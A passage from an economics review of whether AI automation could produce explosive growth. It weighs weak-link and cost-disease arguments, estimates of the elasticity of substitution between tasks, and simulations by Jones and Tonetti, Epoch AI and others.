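All these gains are finite, but they could still arrive quickly. If the economy became 72 times larger in 15 years, it would grow by 33% a year, which is explosive growth by Davidson's definition. Spread over 50 years, the same gain would mean growth of 9% a year. A 3.6-fold gain would mean 9% a year over 15 years and under 3% over 50. Weak links therefore don't rule out a period of extremely fast growth, but they do rule out output becoming infinite at a finite date, as long as people keep a fixed set of essential tasks.

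What happens once the economy nears the ceiling is a separate matter, because the ceiling itself may move. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

| Tasks left to people | Growth in the long run | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set, for ever | As fast as people improve at those tasks | Rises to 100% |
| None after some date | Explodes | Falls to zero |
| A shrinking share that never reaches zero | Steady or explosive | Can stay stable |

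If some tasks always need a person, Baumol's conclusion holds in full. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for such tasks include calming a patient with dementia during a bad night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Machines eventually produce practically unlimited output in everything else, so further growth depends only on progress in these tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at them by 0.5% a year. Growth at that rate would be slower than today's, but society would be much richer, and nearly all income would go to the people who do such work.

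### When machines can do everything

Aghion and colleagues found that with σ below one, growth explodes only if machines can do every task. Output is then proportional to capital, and the fixed supply of labour no longer limits it. A fixed fraction of output goes into new machines, which produce more output and so more machines. If technology also keeps improving, output per machine rises, so the growth rate keeps rising too. This is a Type I explosion, in which output stays finite at every date.

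Automating research has a stronger effect. More machines make more discoveries, which make the machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines. Output can then become infinite in a finite time, provided earlier discoveries make later ones easier to find.

Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that innovation has been getting harder. Part of the reason may be that scientists need ever longer to learn what others already know, and AI could help here by absorbing far more than a person can. But if the easy discoveries are running out, AI will face that problem too. They compare this to fishing in a pond, where a better fisherman doesn't increase the number of fish.

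The weak link doesn't have to be human, either. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. If energy is essential, an economy without human workers could still have a cost disease, with power generation as the slow-improving sector.

Full automation is required only if σ is below one. At σ = 1, Aghion and colleagues show that output can become infinite even if only some of the work is automated. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and growth explodes if output responds strongly enough to new ideas. Their published proof contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and fixed.

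### When the human share keeps shrinking

People might also always keep some tasks, but fewer over time. As firms automate more tasks, workers concentrate on those that remain, which raises the ceiling on output. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling grows at about x/(1−σ) a year. At σ = 0.3 and x = 2%, that is 2.9%. Growth is therefore steady if x is constant and can explode only if x keeps rising.

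It can, because growth pays for research and research speeds up automation. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of this feedback in a number Φ (phi), which is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the economy puts 1% more output into research. If Φ is above one, each round of growth brings about a larger one and growth explodes. If it is below one and population grows at rate n, growth settles at

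Φn/(1−Φ)

Fitting the model to American private business as a whole gives Φ = 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, the formula gives eventual growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06, and growth explodes even though people still do a few tasks.

The formula is extremely sensitive to Φ when Φ is close to one. A Φ of 0.8 would give growth of 4% a year, and 0.99 would give 99%. No one can measure Φ that precisely, so I would put little weight on the 19% figure.

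Other models also produce explosions while some tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies the task model to AI research, holding the numbers of researchers and chips fixed. Progress accelerates without end only if two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it gets out of each chip. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the same computing power is spread too thinly across them. The return to research on each must exceed one, meaning that doubling cumulative research more than doubles the capacity in question. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The explosion is in AI progress and need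 not carry over to the rest of the economy.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, get a similar result from a model in which every task the economy performs produces data that can train machines to do it. With a fixed stock of capital, the human share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly. For example, it might halve in ten years, halve again over the next twenty, and again over the next forty. People keep the remaining tasks, even though machines could do them, because the machines are more useful elsewhere. If the economy can instead reinvest its output in more capital, growth explodes at a finite date, while wages stagnate in the long run. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which output can become infinite despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

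Explosive growth could still happen even if some task always needs a person. To rule it out, a sceptic has to show that people will keep a fixed share of essential work, or that their share will shrink too slowly for growth to explode.

### Whether the remaining work is essential

The café cannot serve a meal without cooks, but it could do without a pianist. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) bases a theory of growth on this distinction. Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises the AI company Anthropic, calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only when the amount of that work increases or its value rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same and its value stays within bounds. Producing energy, growing food and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo suggests that literature, hospitality,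 the courts and academic economics may be supplementary.

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power could do any task, including physical work through machines, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did one such task, its output would stay flat while everything else grew. The task's value would therefore rise until it exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do it, and automating it would become profitable.

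From then on, output grows as fast as computing power. People can still work, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. This cap on wages ends the cost disease, because a quartet's wages no longer rise with output in the rest of the economy. Labour's share of income falls towards zero and, if technology is constant, wages level off while the economy keeps growing.

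Restrepo finds no explosion in the mathematical sense, even when AI does all the research. This is largely because he takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Aghion and colleagues let an economy reinvest its output in ever more machines. Growth in his model can still be explosive by Davidson's standard. If computing power grew by 30% a year, output would too, even without new discoveries.

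Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, doubt that a computer could ever replace an athlete, since people watch sport to see other people struggle. But they point out that growth doesn't require it, because machines only need to do some set of tasks that can expand output indefinitely on its own. If human athletes are supplementary, the economy can grow without limit even if athletes never play any faster.

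Their objections concern the rest of the argument. Rare minerals could become the bottleneck even if labour no longer is. Computing power may not keep growing as it has, because chip components are approaching the size of atoms. The yearly improvement in processor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–13, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also expected some abilities, such as those tested by ARC-AGI-2, to need vastly more computing power. The best AI at the time scored 16% on this reasoning test, but newer models have scored far higher.

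Their most awkward objection for Restrepo is that the income effect shifts spending towards things like health care, education and entertainment as people get richer. He assumes instead that people are twice as well off if the economy produces twice as much of everything. If what people want from these services is another person's attention, work that looks supplementary today could take up more and more of their spending, and might then matter as much as work that looks essential.

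## How easily stagnant work can be replaced

The gain from automating all cognitive work depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which nobody has measured directly. Economists infer it from studies of other elasticities of substitution, which are also written σ.

### Three elasticities

When a hotel raises its prices, some families stay at home and buy a bigger television instead. The σ between goods in consumption measures how readily they do this. When laundry workers' pay rises, the hotel may buy better washing machines and employ fewer people. The σ between capital and labour measures how readily it does this. The hotel needs both clean sheets and working showers. If laundry were free, the hotel could change the sheets twice a day, but that would not make up for a broken shower. The σ between these two tasks is therefore close to zero, even though machines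 replace laundry workers easily.

In Baumol's 1967 model and its successors, which are used to study whether spending shifts towards stagnant industries, σ measures substitution between goods. In models that treat all machines as one input and all workers as another, σ measures substitution between capital and labour, which is needed, for instance, to predict how investment affects labour's share of income. In the AI models of Aghion and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti, σ measures substitution between tasks. When such a model covers the whole economy, it includes both the hotel's tasks and the television factory's, so its σ depends on both what firms can rearrange and what customers will accept.

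For broad groups of goods, σ in consumption is usually below one. In *Structural Change With Long-Run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) estimated it from household surveys in the United States and India and from postwar data for 39 countries. They found that farm products, manufactures and services are complements, but that rising incomes shifted spending between them more than price changes did. Nordhaus's industry figures imply a σ of roughly 0.8. Between narrower groups, such as different kinds of services, σ may be one or higher.

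### Estimates for capital and labour

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. But technology changes at the same time, which makes σ hard to measure. Suppose relative wages and capital per worker both rise by 2% a year. If technology has favoured neither workers nor machines, σ is one. But if new technology makes each hour of work 2% more effective every year and does nothing for machines, any value of σ fits the figures. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that σ can't be determined from data of this kind without further assumptions.

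*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the value of one that most macroeconomic models assume for convenience. But imprecise estimates tended to be higher than precise ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish large positive results. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Also giving more weight to better methods lowers it to 0.3, with a 95% interval that extends up to 0.6. Which methods are better is partly a matter of judgement, but preferring studies that compare industries instead of countries, and that use information on the return to capital as well as on wages, is enough to reach 0.3.

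Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American factories in high-wage and low-wage places instead of using national time series. Because local wages may reflect local technology, they also isolated wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. They estimated that σ within a factory was between 0.3 and 0.5.

For manufacturing as a whole it was higher, at 0.5 to 0.7, because dearer labour also helps factories that use little of it to win customers from those that use a lot. Leaving out bought-in materials, the relation is

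σ for the sector = (1 − χ) × σ within a factory + χ × elasticity of customers' demand

where χ (chi) is zero if all factories use the same mix of capital and labour, and one if each uses only capital or only labour. With σ at 0.4 within factories, an elasticity of demand of 3 and χ at 0.1, σ for the sector is 0.66. Even an estimate for capital and labour therefore contains some consumer choice.

Jones and Tonetti also cite Young (2025), whose estimates of 0.4–0.5 come from a model that includes materials and services bought from other firms. Together, these studies suggest that σ between capital and labour in general is below one, but they don't show whether it is nearer 0.3 or 0.7.

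### From capital and labour to tasks

Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as an upper limit on σ between tasks. In their model, firms respond in two ways when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. They shift somewhat from tasks that need people to tasks that machines already do, by an amount that depends on σ between tasks, and they automate more tasks. If wages rise by 10%, the first response might raise capital per worker by 3% and the second by another 2%. An economist would then measure σ between capital and labour as 0.5, although σ between tasks was only 0.3.

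This makes their choice of 0.3 for σ between tasks reasonable, but it is an assumption. If the true σ between capital and labour is 0.3, as Gechert and colleagues prefer, σ between tasks should be even lower. If the true σ between capital and labour is 0.6, σ between tasks could be 0.3 or 0.5.

The upper limit also depends on the assumption that a machine can do an automated task entirely on its own. Coey suggests that people and machines may instead do bottleneck tasks together. Imagine an economy in which every task needs one worker and one laptop. Capital per worker never changes, so σ between capital and labour is zero, however easily firms and customers can switch from one task to another. The capital–labour figure would then understate σ between tasks.

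The next table uses Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business to show how much the ease of replacing stagnant work matters. The middle column gives the most that TFP could have grown since 1950 if machines had improved no faster than people. The last column applies their approximate formula for Φ, which must exceed one for growth to explode, with the other inputs unchanged.

| σ between tasks | TFP growth without machines' faster improvement, at most | Φ |
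|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.9% | 1.3 |

So the evidence barely distinguishes some values of σ that imply steady growth from others that imply explosive growth. The middle column gives some reason to doubt a σ of 0.5, since productivity is unlikely to have otherwise fallen by 0.9% a year for seven decades. Automation may instead have been slower than ChatGPT estimated. If it was half as fast, that problem disappears, but Φ at a σ of 0.5 also drops to about 0.7.

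### Computers' falling share of income

Jones and Tonetti support a σ below one with evidence from computers. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as expected when something gets cheaper and σ is below one.

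Computing's share fell surprisingly little between 2000 and 2023, from 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing became 10% cheaper every year relative to everything else, its share should have fallen to 0.8% with σ at 0.3. The actual fall implies a σ of about 0.85, or even closer to one if computing became cheaper faster than that.

Jones and Tonetti's model can accommodate this, because computers also keep taking over new tasks, which offsets the effect of falling prices. Something like that must have happened in the late 1990s, when computing's share rose even as it got cheaper. But then the share reflects only the net effect of the two forces, so it is compatible with a σ of 0.3 or of 0.85.

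The fall can be read in other ways. Investment was at the peak of a boom in 2000, and the share is only 0.7 points below its pre-boom level. Spending may also have moved from hardware to software, as Baumol found for computing budgets in the 1970s. *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024) reports that the share of value added going to information and communication equipment in nine European countries fell from 1.2% to 0.8% between 1996 and 2020. The share going to intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 3.6% to 5.1%.

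Jerbashian estimates that equipment and intellectual property complement each other but together substitute for labour. If that is right, a falling share for computers doesn't show that computing as a whole is a poor replacement for people. But the result depends on the method. Jerbashian's detailed model implies a σ above one between labour and all capital combined, while estimating that σ directly from the same database gives a value below one.

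Accounting may also explain part of the fall. Economists often infer what equipment earns from the return its owner needs, which includes compensation for the equipment losing value. When computer prices fall quickly, this required return is high. When prices fall more slowly, the required return drops, and economists attribute less income to each computer. Jerbashian found a steep drop of this kind in the return on European equipment.

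### Chips and researchers

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI software faster and faster without additional computing power. Whether this can happen depends partly on how well more research effort can make up for limited compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that such an explosion is plausible if σ between compute and researchers is above one. If σ is below one, researchers produce ideas faster than they can test them on the available chips. An explosion then requires discoveries to make later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

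One study estimated σ from 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compared research compute per employee with pay relative to the rental price of chips. One version of the estimate counts raw computing power, and the other counts how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
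|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two methods give different results because models grew so quickly. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes. But if computing power halves in price while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. By that measure, labs were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which is how buyers treat complements.

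Neither column is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every lab and year, and they warn that it could make the second column badly wrong. In the first column, changing how they calculate chip prices moves σ from well above one to slightly below it.

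More data of the same kind would not show how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, raw computing power is the right measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed for this reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that labs often use much of their compute for experiments, so a shortage could matter a great deal.

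σ between research tasks is a separate matter, and Tadepalli finds that it makes surprisingly little difference. Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI. Models of this kind usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, on the basis of the capital–labour estimates discussed above. Yet learning the true value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, against 45% for the rate at which AI becomes more efficient.

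This is because the range of research tasks AI can do is growing quickly. With Tadepalli's other central estimates, the return to research on that range would still be about 1.35 if σ were zero, above the value of 1 required for an explosion. Fast enough automation can therefore lead to an explosion even when tasks are very strong complements. But Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, the input that Whitfill and Wu worry about.

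### Whether the past is a guide

All these estimates describe economies in which relative prices changed gradually, or places where they differed moderately. Oberfield and Raval's factories, for example, faced somewhat higher wages in one city than in another. AI could make some kinds of cognitive work a hundred times cheaper, and σ may not be the same for a change of that size. Growiec and Mućk (2015) used postwar American data to fit models in which σ varies, for example with capital per worker. Martinez (2019), in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares*, derives the economy-wide σ from the distribution of automation across firms, so σ can change as automation spreads.

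Firms also need time to reorganise. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into tasks and jobs. AI can run several adjacent steps as a chain, without a person in between. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a job but not the second, so a worker has to take over for the second step and then hand the work back. Once AI can do the second step as well, both handovers disappear. A small improvement in AI can therefore produce a large gain that an economist would not have predicted from the earlier improvements alone.

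Buyers and inventors can also bypass a task instead of automating it. E-mail, for example, removed the need to deliver many letters. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks and treats inventions as better ways of doing them, as when a tractor replaces an ox and plough. They considered letting new products introduce new tasks, but left this out because it made the model much more complicated.

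Coey adds that their model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas firms would have strong reasons to focus it on the bottlenecks. This is probably the best argument against relying on past values, because the reward for removing a bottleneck grows with its share of spending.

Oberfield and Raval calculate that if technology itself adapts to wages and the cost of capital, σ lies between their baseline estimate and one. In their framework, this adaptation makes labour easier to replace, but labour and capital remain complements.

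Computing is also a large change that has already happened. Over half a century, its price has fallen enormously, firms have reorganised their offices and factories around it, and customers have taken up many new products. If σ between computing and everything else had been 2, the 10% yearly price fall in the earlier example would have raised computers' share of income from 4.3% to about a third. Jones points out that people still have to decide what to calculate.

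The history of computing is good evidence against a σ far above one, but it doesn't justify a value as low as 0.3. The computers in that history also couldn't do most tasks at any price. If AI can make decisions as well as calculate, the tasks that require decisions are no longer weak links, and σ between them and other tasks matters much less.

### How to measure σ when prices collapse

According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett used the shift to working at home during the pandemic to infer how well remote and in-person work substitute for each other. At the optimistic value of σ, 10, a thousandfold increase in remote workers would multiply output by about 300. At the pessimistic value, 0.5, output would increase 1.5 to 3 times. But a meeting held by video is the same task in a different place, so the move to online meetings is weak evidence about whether more accountants can make up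 for a shortage of plumbers.

Experiments would be more informative. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ in AI research. A lab could give some teams twice as much compute as others and see how much faster they progress, then repeat the comparison with additional researchers or AI agents. Varying the size of the experiments would also show whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

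For the wider economy, the best opportunity to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, is work that AI suddenly makes much cheaper, such as translation or programming. If an industry spends half its budget on programming and the relative price of programming falls by 90%, programming's new share of the budget depends heavily on σ.

| σ | Programming's share after the price fall |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% |
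| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 76% |

These differences are large enough to see even in rough accounts. To interpret them, economists would need to record which tasks AI has taken over separately from how much of each task the industry does, since computers' share of income depends on both. They would also need a price fall that wasn't caused by the industry's own progress, for example because an AI service reached some countries earlier than others. Finally, they would need to follow new firms and products for several years, because existing firms may be the slowest to reorganise.

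## Simulations of growth under partial and full automation

The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) determines how tightly the remaining human tasks limit output. A growth forecast also requires assumptions about how fast those tasks are automated, whether some never will be, and how much research speeds up as output grows. Simulations assign values to these factors and calculate the economy's path year by year. The most detailed simulation from the weak-links side is Jones and Tonetti's, which they first fitted to historical US data.

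### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts. A baseline covers general progress and people's own improvement at their tasks. Machines improve faster than people, and the difference counts in proportion to capital's share of income:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For American private business between 1950 and 2023, this comes to

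1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Nobody records how fast people improve at given tasks, so the baseline rate is estimated by elimination. Output per worker and labour's share of income imply that the effective productivity of labour rose by 2.3% a year. Part of that rise comes from automation, because when machines take over some tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer of them and gets more of each done. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining human tasks every year adds 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4%. This slightly exceeds the total rise, leaving −0.1% a year for everything else.

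This step assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox. Machines can easily do things that people find hard, such as solving complex equations, but struggle with things that people do without thinking, such as walking. If firms had instead automated the tasks that used little labour, the baseline could be higher than −0.1%.

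The same sum shows why TFP growth would have been 87% lower if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines' output would have kept getting cheaper and, with σ below one, capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%. The second term in the sum would have almost vanished as a result. At 1.2% a year, TFP rises about 2.4-fold in 73 years, but it rises by only about 12% if the growth rate is 87% lower.

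| Sector, and year automation stops | Remaining human tasks automated per year | TFP growth per year | Part of growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software, 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 50% |

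The losses in single industries are smaller partly because automation stops later in most of them, which leaves less time for losses to build up. The calculation also assumes that inventors keep working on the same things as before. If machines could take over no new tasks, many inventors would presumably have looked for ways to help people do the remaining ones, and less growth would have been lost.

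The share of growth due to automation depends on how it is measured, even within this one model. The switch from worker to machine contributes nothing in itself, but stopping all further automation in 1950 removes 87% of growth. In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti put automation's share at "around half". They compare the problem to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple added little in its first year and a great deal since, so the answer depends on how long it counts as new.

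### The ChatGPT estimates

The automation rates in the table came from a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources. Jones and Tonetti first had it list at least a hundred essential tasks for a sector, all of which people could in principle do and which already existed in 1950. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti took the simple average. They had considered hiring research assistants instead but expected difficulty keeping their standards consistent.

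In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this estimate the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and stopping automation in 1950 removed essentially all TFP growth. By March, the gap was 3.6 percentage points for private business.

If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the historical result is much weaker. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks then explains only 1.2 of the 2.3 points, so the baseline can be as high as 1.1% a year, which is nearly all of TFP growth. The machines' lead shrinks to the 0.1 points mentioned earlier, and the loss from stopping automation might be as little as 0.04 points a year. The lead and the loss are both minimum figures, so automation could still have mattered more, but this method would no longer provide evidence that it did.

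Changing σ has less effect. The minimum loss is 57% of TFP growth when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5, and the latter means productivity would have fallen. So the claim that automation drove most of America's productivity growth holds up reasonably well across values of σ, but it depends on a language model's description of factories and offices in 1957.

### If AI continues past patterns

In their simulation of the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that a fixed share of output funds research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines a lot and people slightly. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up research. The simulation starts in 2020, with σ at 0.3, and they run it for each of the three long-run cases described earlier. In the case with permanent human work, people keep 3% of tasks.

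In the first scenario, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been if growth had stayed at its initial rate. (The two figures don't quite fit. A steady rise to 2.5% by 2075 would put incomes only 7 or 8% above trend in 2060, so growth in the simulation probably gets there earlier.)

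Growth looks the same in all three versions of the simulation for about 75 years, so an economist watching GDP in 2090 would still be unable to tell which way the economy was heading. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task, and eventually falls towards 0.5% if people keep 3% of tasks.

AI may explain less of even this small acceleration than it seems to. To match the historical data, the simulation starts with a drag on growth of 0.6 percentage points a year from unexplained causes, which could include resources going to the wrong firms. Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag slowly fades to zero. That alone eventually raises growth by about 0.6 points, more than the whole acceleration by 2075, so it is unclear how much of the early acceleration comes from faster automation.

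The slow scenario fits the historical record. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next to do so. He considers this view pessimistic but possible.

### If everything improves like computers

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when incomes are about 2.4 times the old trend. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always keep some essential tasks. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the model's assumptions must have failed by that date.

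The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, so its intervals are more informative than its calendar dates. Growth takes roughly twenty years to rise from 4% to 10%, and the explosion comes less than twenty years after that.

Jones and Tonetti describe the two scenarios as extremes and say reality is likely to be a mix. The fast scenario is milder than its name suggests. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year, but as much as 9 percentage points of that was baseline progress, which the simulation leaves out. It includes only how much faster machines improved than people. It also starts by automating 4% of the remaining human tasks a year, and at that rate half of them would still be left after 17 years. Someone who expects robots to do most jobs by 2035 would not accept the fast scenario as an upper limit.

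The projections have also changed with each revision. In January, Jones and Tonetti projected output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060, and Coey used the 4% figure to illustrate how little economists expect from AI. By March the 19% had become 13%. In slides from May, Jones shows 15% at what appears to be the same date, while growth in the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law everywhere", climbs to 13% instead of 10%. Bayesian Investor, who dates the 13% to 2040, reports that σ in that version is 0.2. A lower σ by itself would slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

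### What separates the two scenarios

Growth explodes if Φ, the strength of the feedback from research to output, is above one. The two scenarios differ in one step of this feedback.

Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, so 1% more research eventually adds only a third of a per cent to the stock of ideas. In the slow scenario, each extra 1% of ideas makes machines 4.13% better and people 0.5% better. In the fast one, people gain the same 0.5% but machines get 9.96% better. Machines earn about 36% of income in the long run, and their improvement enters with a weight of 0.36/0.64, or about 0.57. The division by 0.64 allows for the fact that better machines produce more output, part of which buys more machines. Altogether,

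slow scenario: Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) ≈ 0.95

fast scenario: Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) ≈ 2.06

Φ also depends on the ChatGPT estimates. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb that ties it to the initial automation rate x:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

With x at 1.7%, Φ is about 1. If x is really half of that and nothing else changes, Φ is about 0.6, and growth eventually settles at around 1.3% a year instead of 19%. Nobody can rule out an error of this size in x, so the slow scenario could turn into one with no lasting acceleration.

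In the simplest equation with a Φ of about 2, where the growth rate is proportional to income raised to the power Φ − 1, income becomes infinite after 1/((2.06 − 1) × 4.2%), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links, because output cannot explode until machines have taken over almost all of them.

### When machines can do everything

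Tom Davidson's 2021 report, the source of the 30% threshold, starts from a feedback loop that growth economists see in most of human history. More food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can build more machines even if people don't have more children. Davidson accepted that automating most tasks might not be enough because of the cost disease, so he asked what would happen if AI could do essentially all of them.

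Trammell and Korinek reviewed this literature and found, as a robust result, that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not be enough to cause it on its own.

Jones and Tonetti's own numbers can show roughly how fast this would be. Once machines do all the work, output grows at

investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation + machines' improvement

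Suppose 20% of output is invested, depreciation is 5% and the ratio of output to capital starts at today's 0.4. If machines improve by 4.1% a year, as in the slow scenario, output grows by 7% a year at first, 11% after ten years and 17% after twenty. If they improve by 10% a year, as in the fast scenario, it grows by 13% at first and 27% after ten years. So removing every weak link makes growth accelerate, but doesn't immediately raise it to 30%. Immediate growth of 30% would require machines far more productive than today's, or people willing to invest much more of their income. Either is possible, since the return on investment would be very high.

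In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu add two routes to explosive growth. First, an AI workforce could expand much faster than a human one, because making chips takes less time than raising people to adulthood. Second, rapid automation could produce a large one-off gain within a few years, as in the earlier example of an economy that becomes 72 times larger in 15 years. This second route could work even if the cost disease makes the total gain finite. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth was plausible, but not certain, if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Their reasons for doubt included the difficulty of quickly expanding inputs such as land and energy, and the possibility that automation will be slow.

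In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simpler ones first. If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually perform every task, no human task holds back growth, and wages collapse. If there is always more complex work, people may keep some of it indefinitely, and wages can keep rising as long as automation is slow enough. Their scenarios range from full automation in five years to full automation never happening. Whether the cost disease is temporary or permanent in their model therefore depends on whether the complexity of human work has a limit, which is unknown.

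### Linking automation to computing power

Most of these models assume a speed of automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive simulation, is designed to derive it from investment. Investment pays for chips and for research on better hardware and software, which together determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each one. The additional output then funds more investment.

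Epoch AI's model includes several settings that can slow growth. Users can set how poorly AI substitutes for the remaining human work, how much it costs to build factories quickly, and whether the economy needs an input in fixed supply, such as land. They can also choose whether people who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones or stop working. In this model, the cost disease slows growth until there is enough effective compute to automate the last task. Users also set how much compute that takes, which largely determines when the slowdown ends.

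The model leaves out some factors that would lower its predicted growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model has no income effects, so people do not shift their spending towards services such as nursing and concerts as they get richer. The list of tasks is fixed, and physical tasks are no harder to automate than those done on a computer. The model also leaves out progress unrelated to AI, which would add to growth. The simulation is useful for comparing the effects of different assumptions, but the accuracy of its growth rates depends on the user's guesses.

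### When research feeds on itself

Jones and Tonetti's simulation assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. It therefore excludes the possibility that research is automated long before other work, for example that AI takes over programming laboratories while people still run kindergartens.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model different kinds of research separately and let progress in each help the others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help software researchers. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research of every kind.

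An invented example shows how two feedback loops can together sustain progress that neither could sustain alone. If improving software by 1% speeds up software research enough to produce another 0.8%, the next rounds bring 0.64% and 0.51%, and progress gradually stops. But if the original 1% also leads to better chips, which add a further 0.3%, each round is 1.1 times as large as the last, and progress accelerates.

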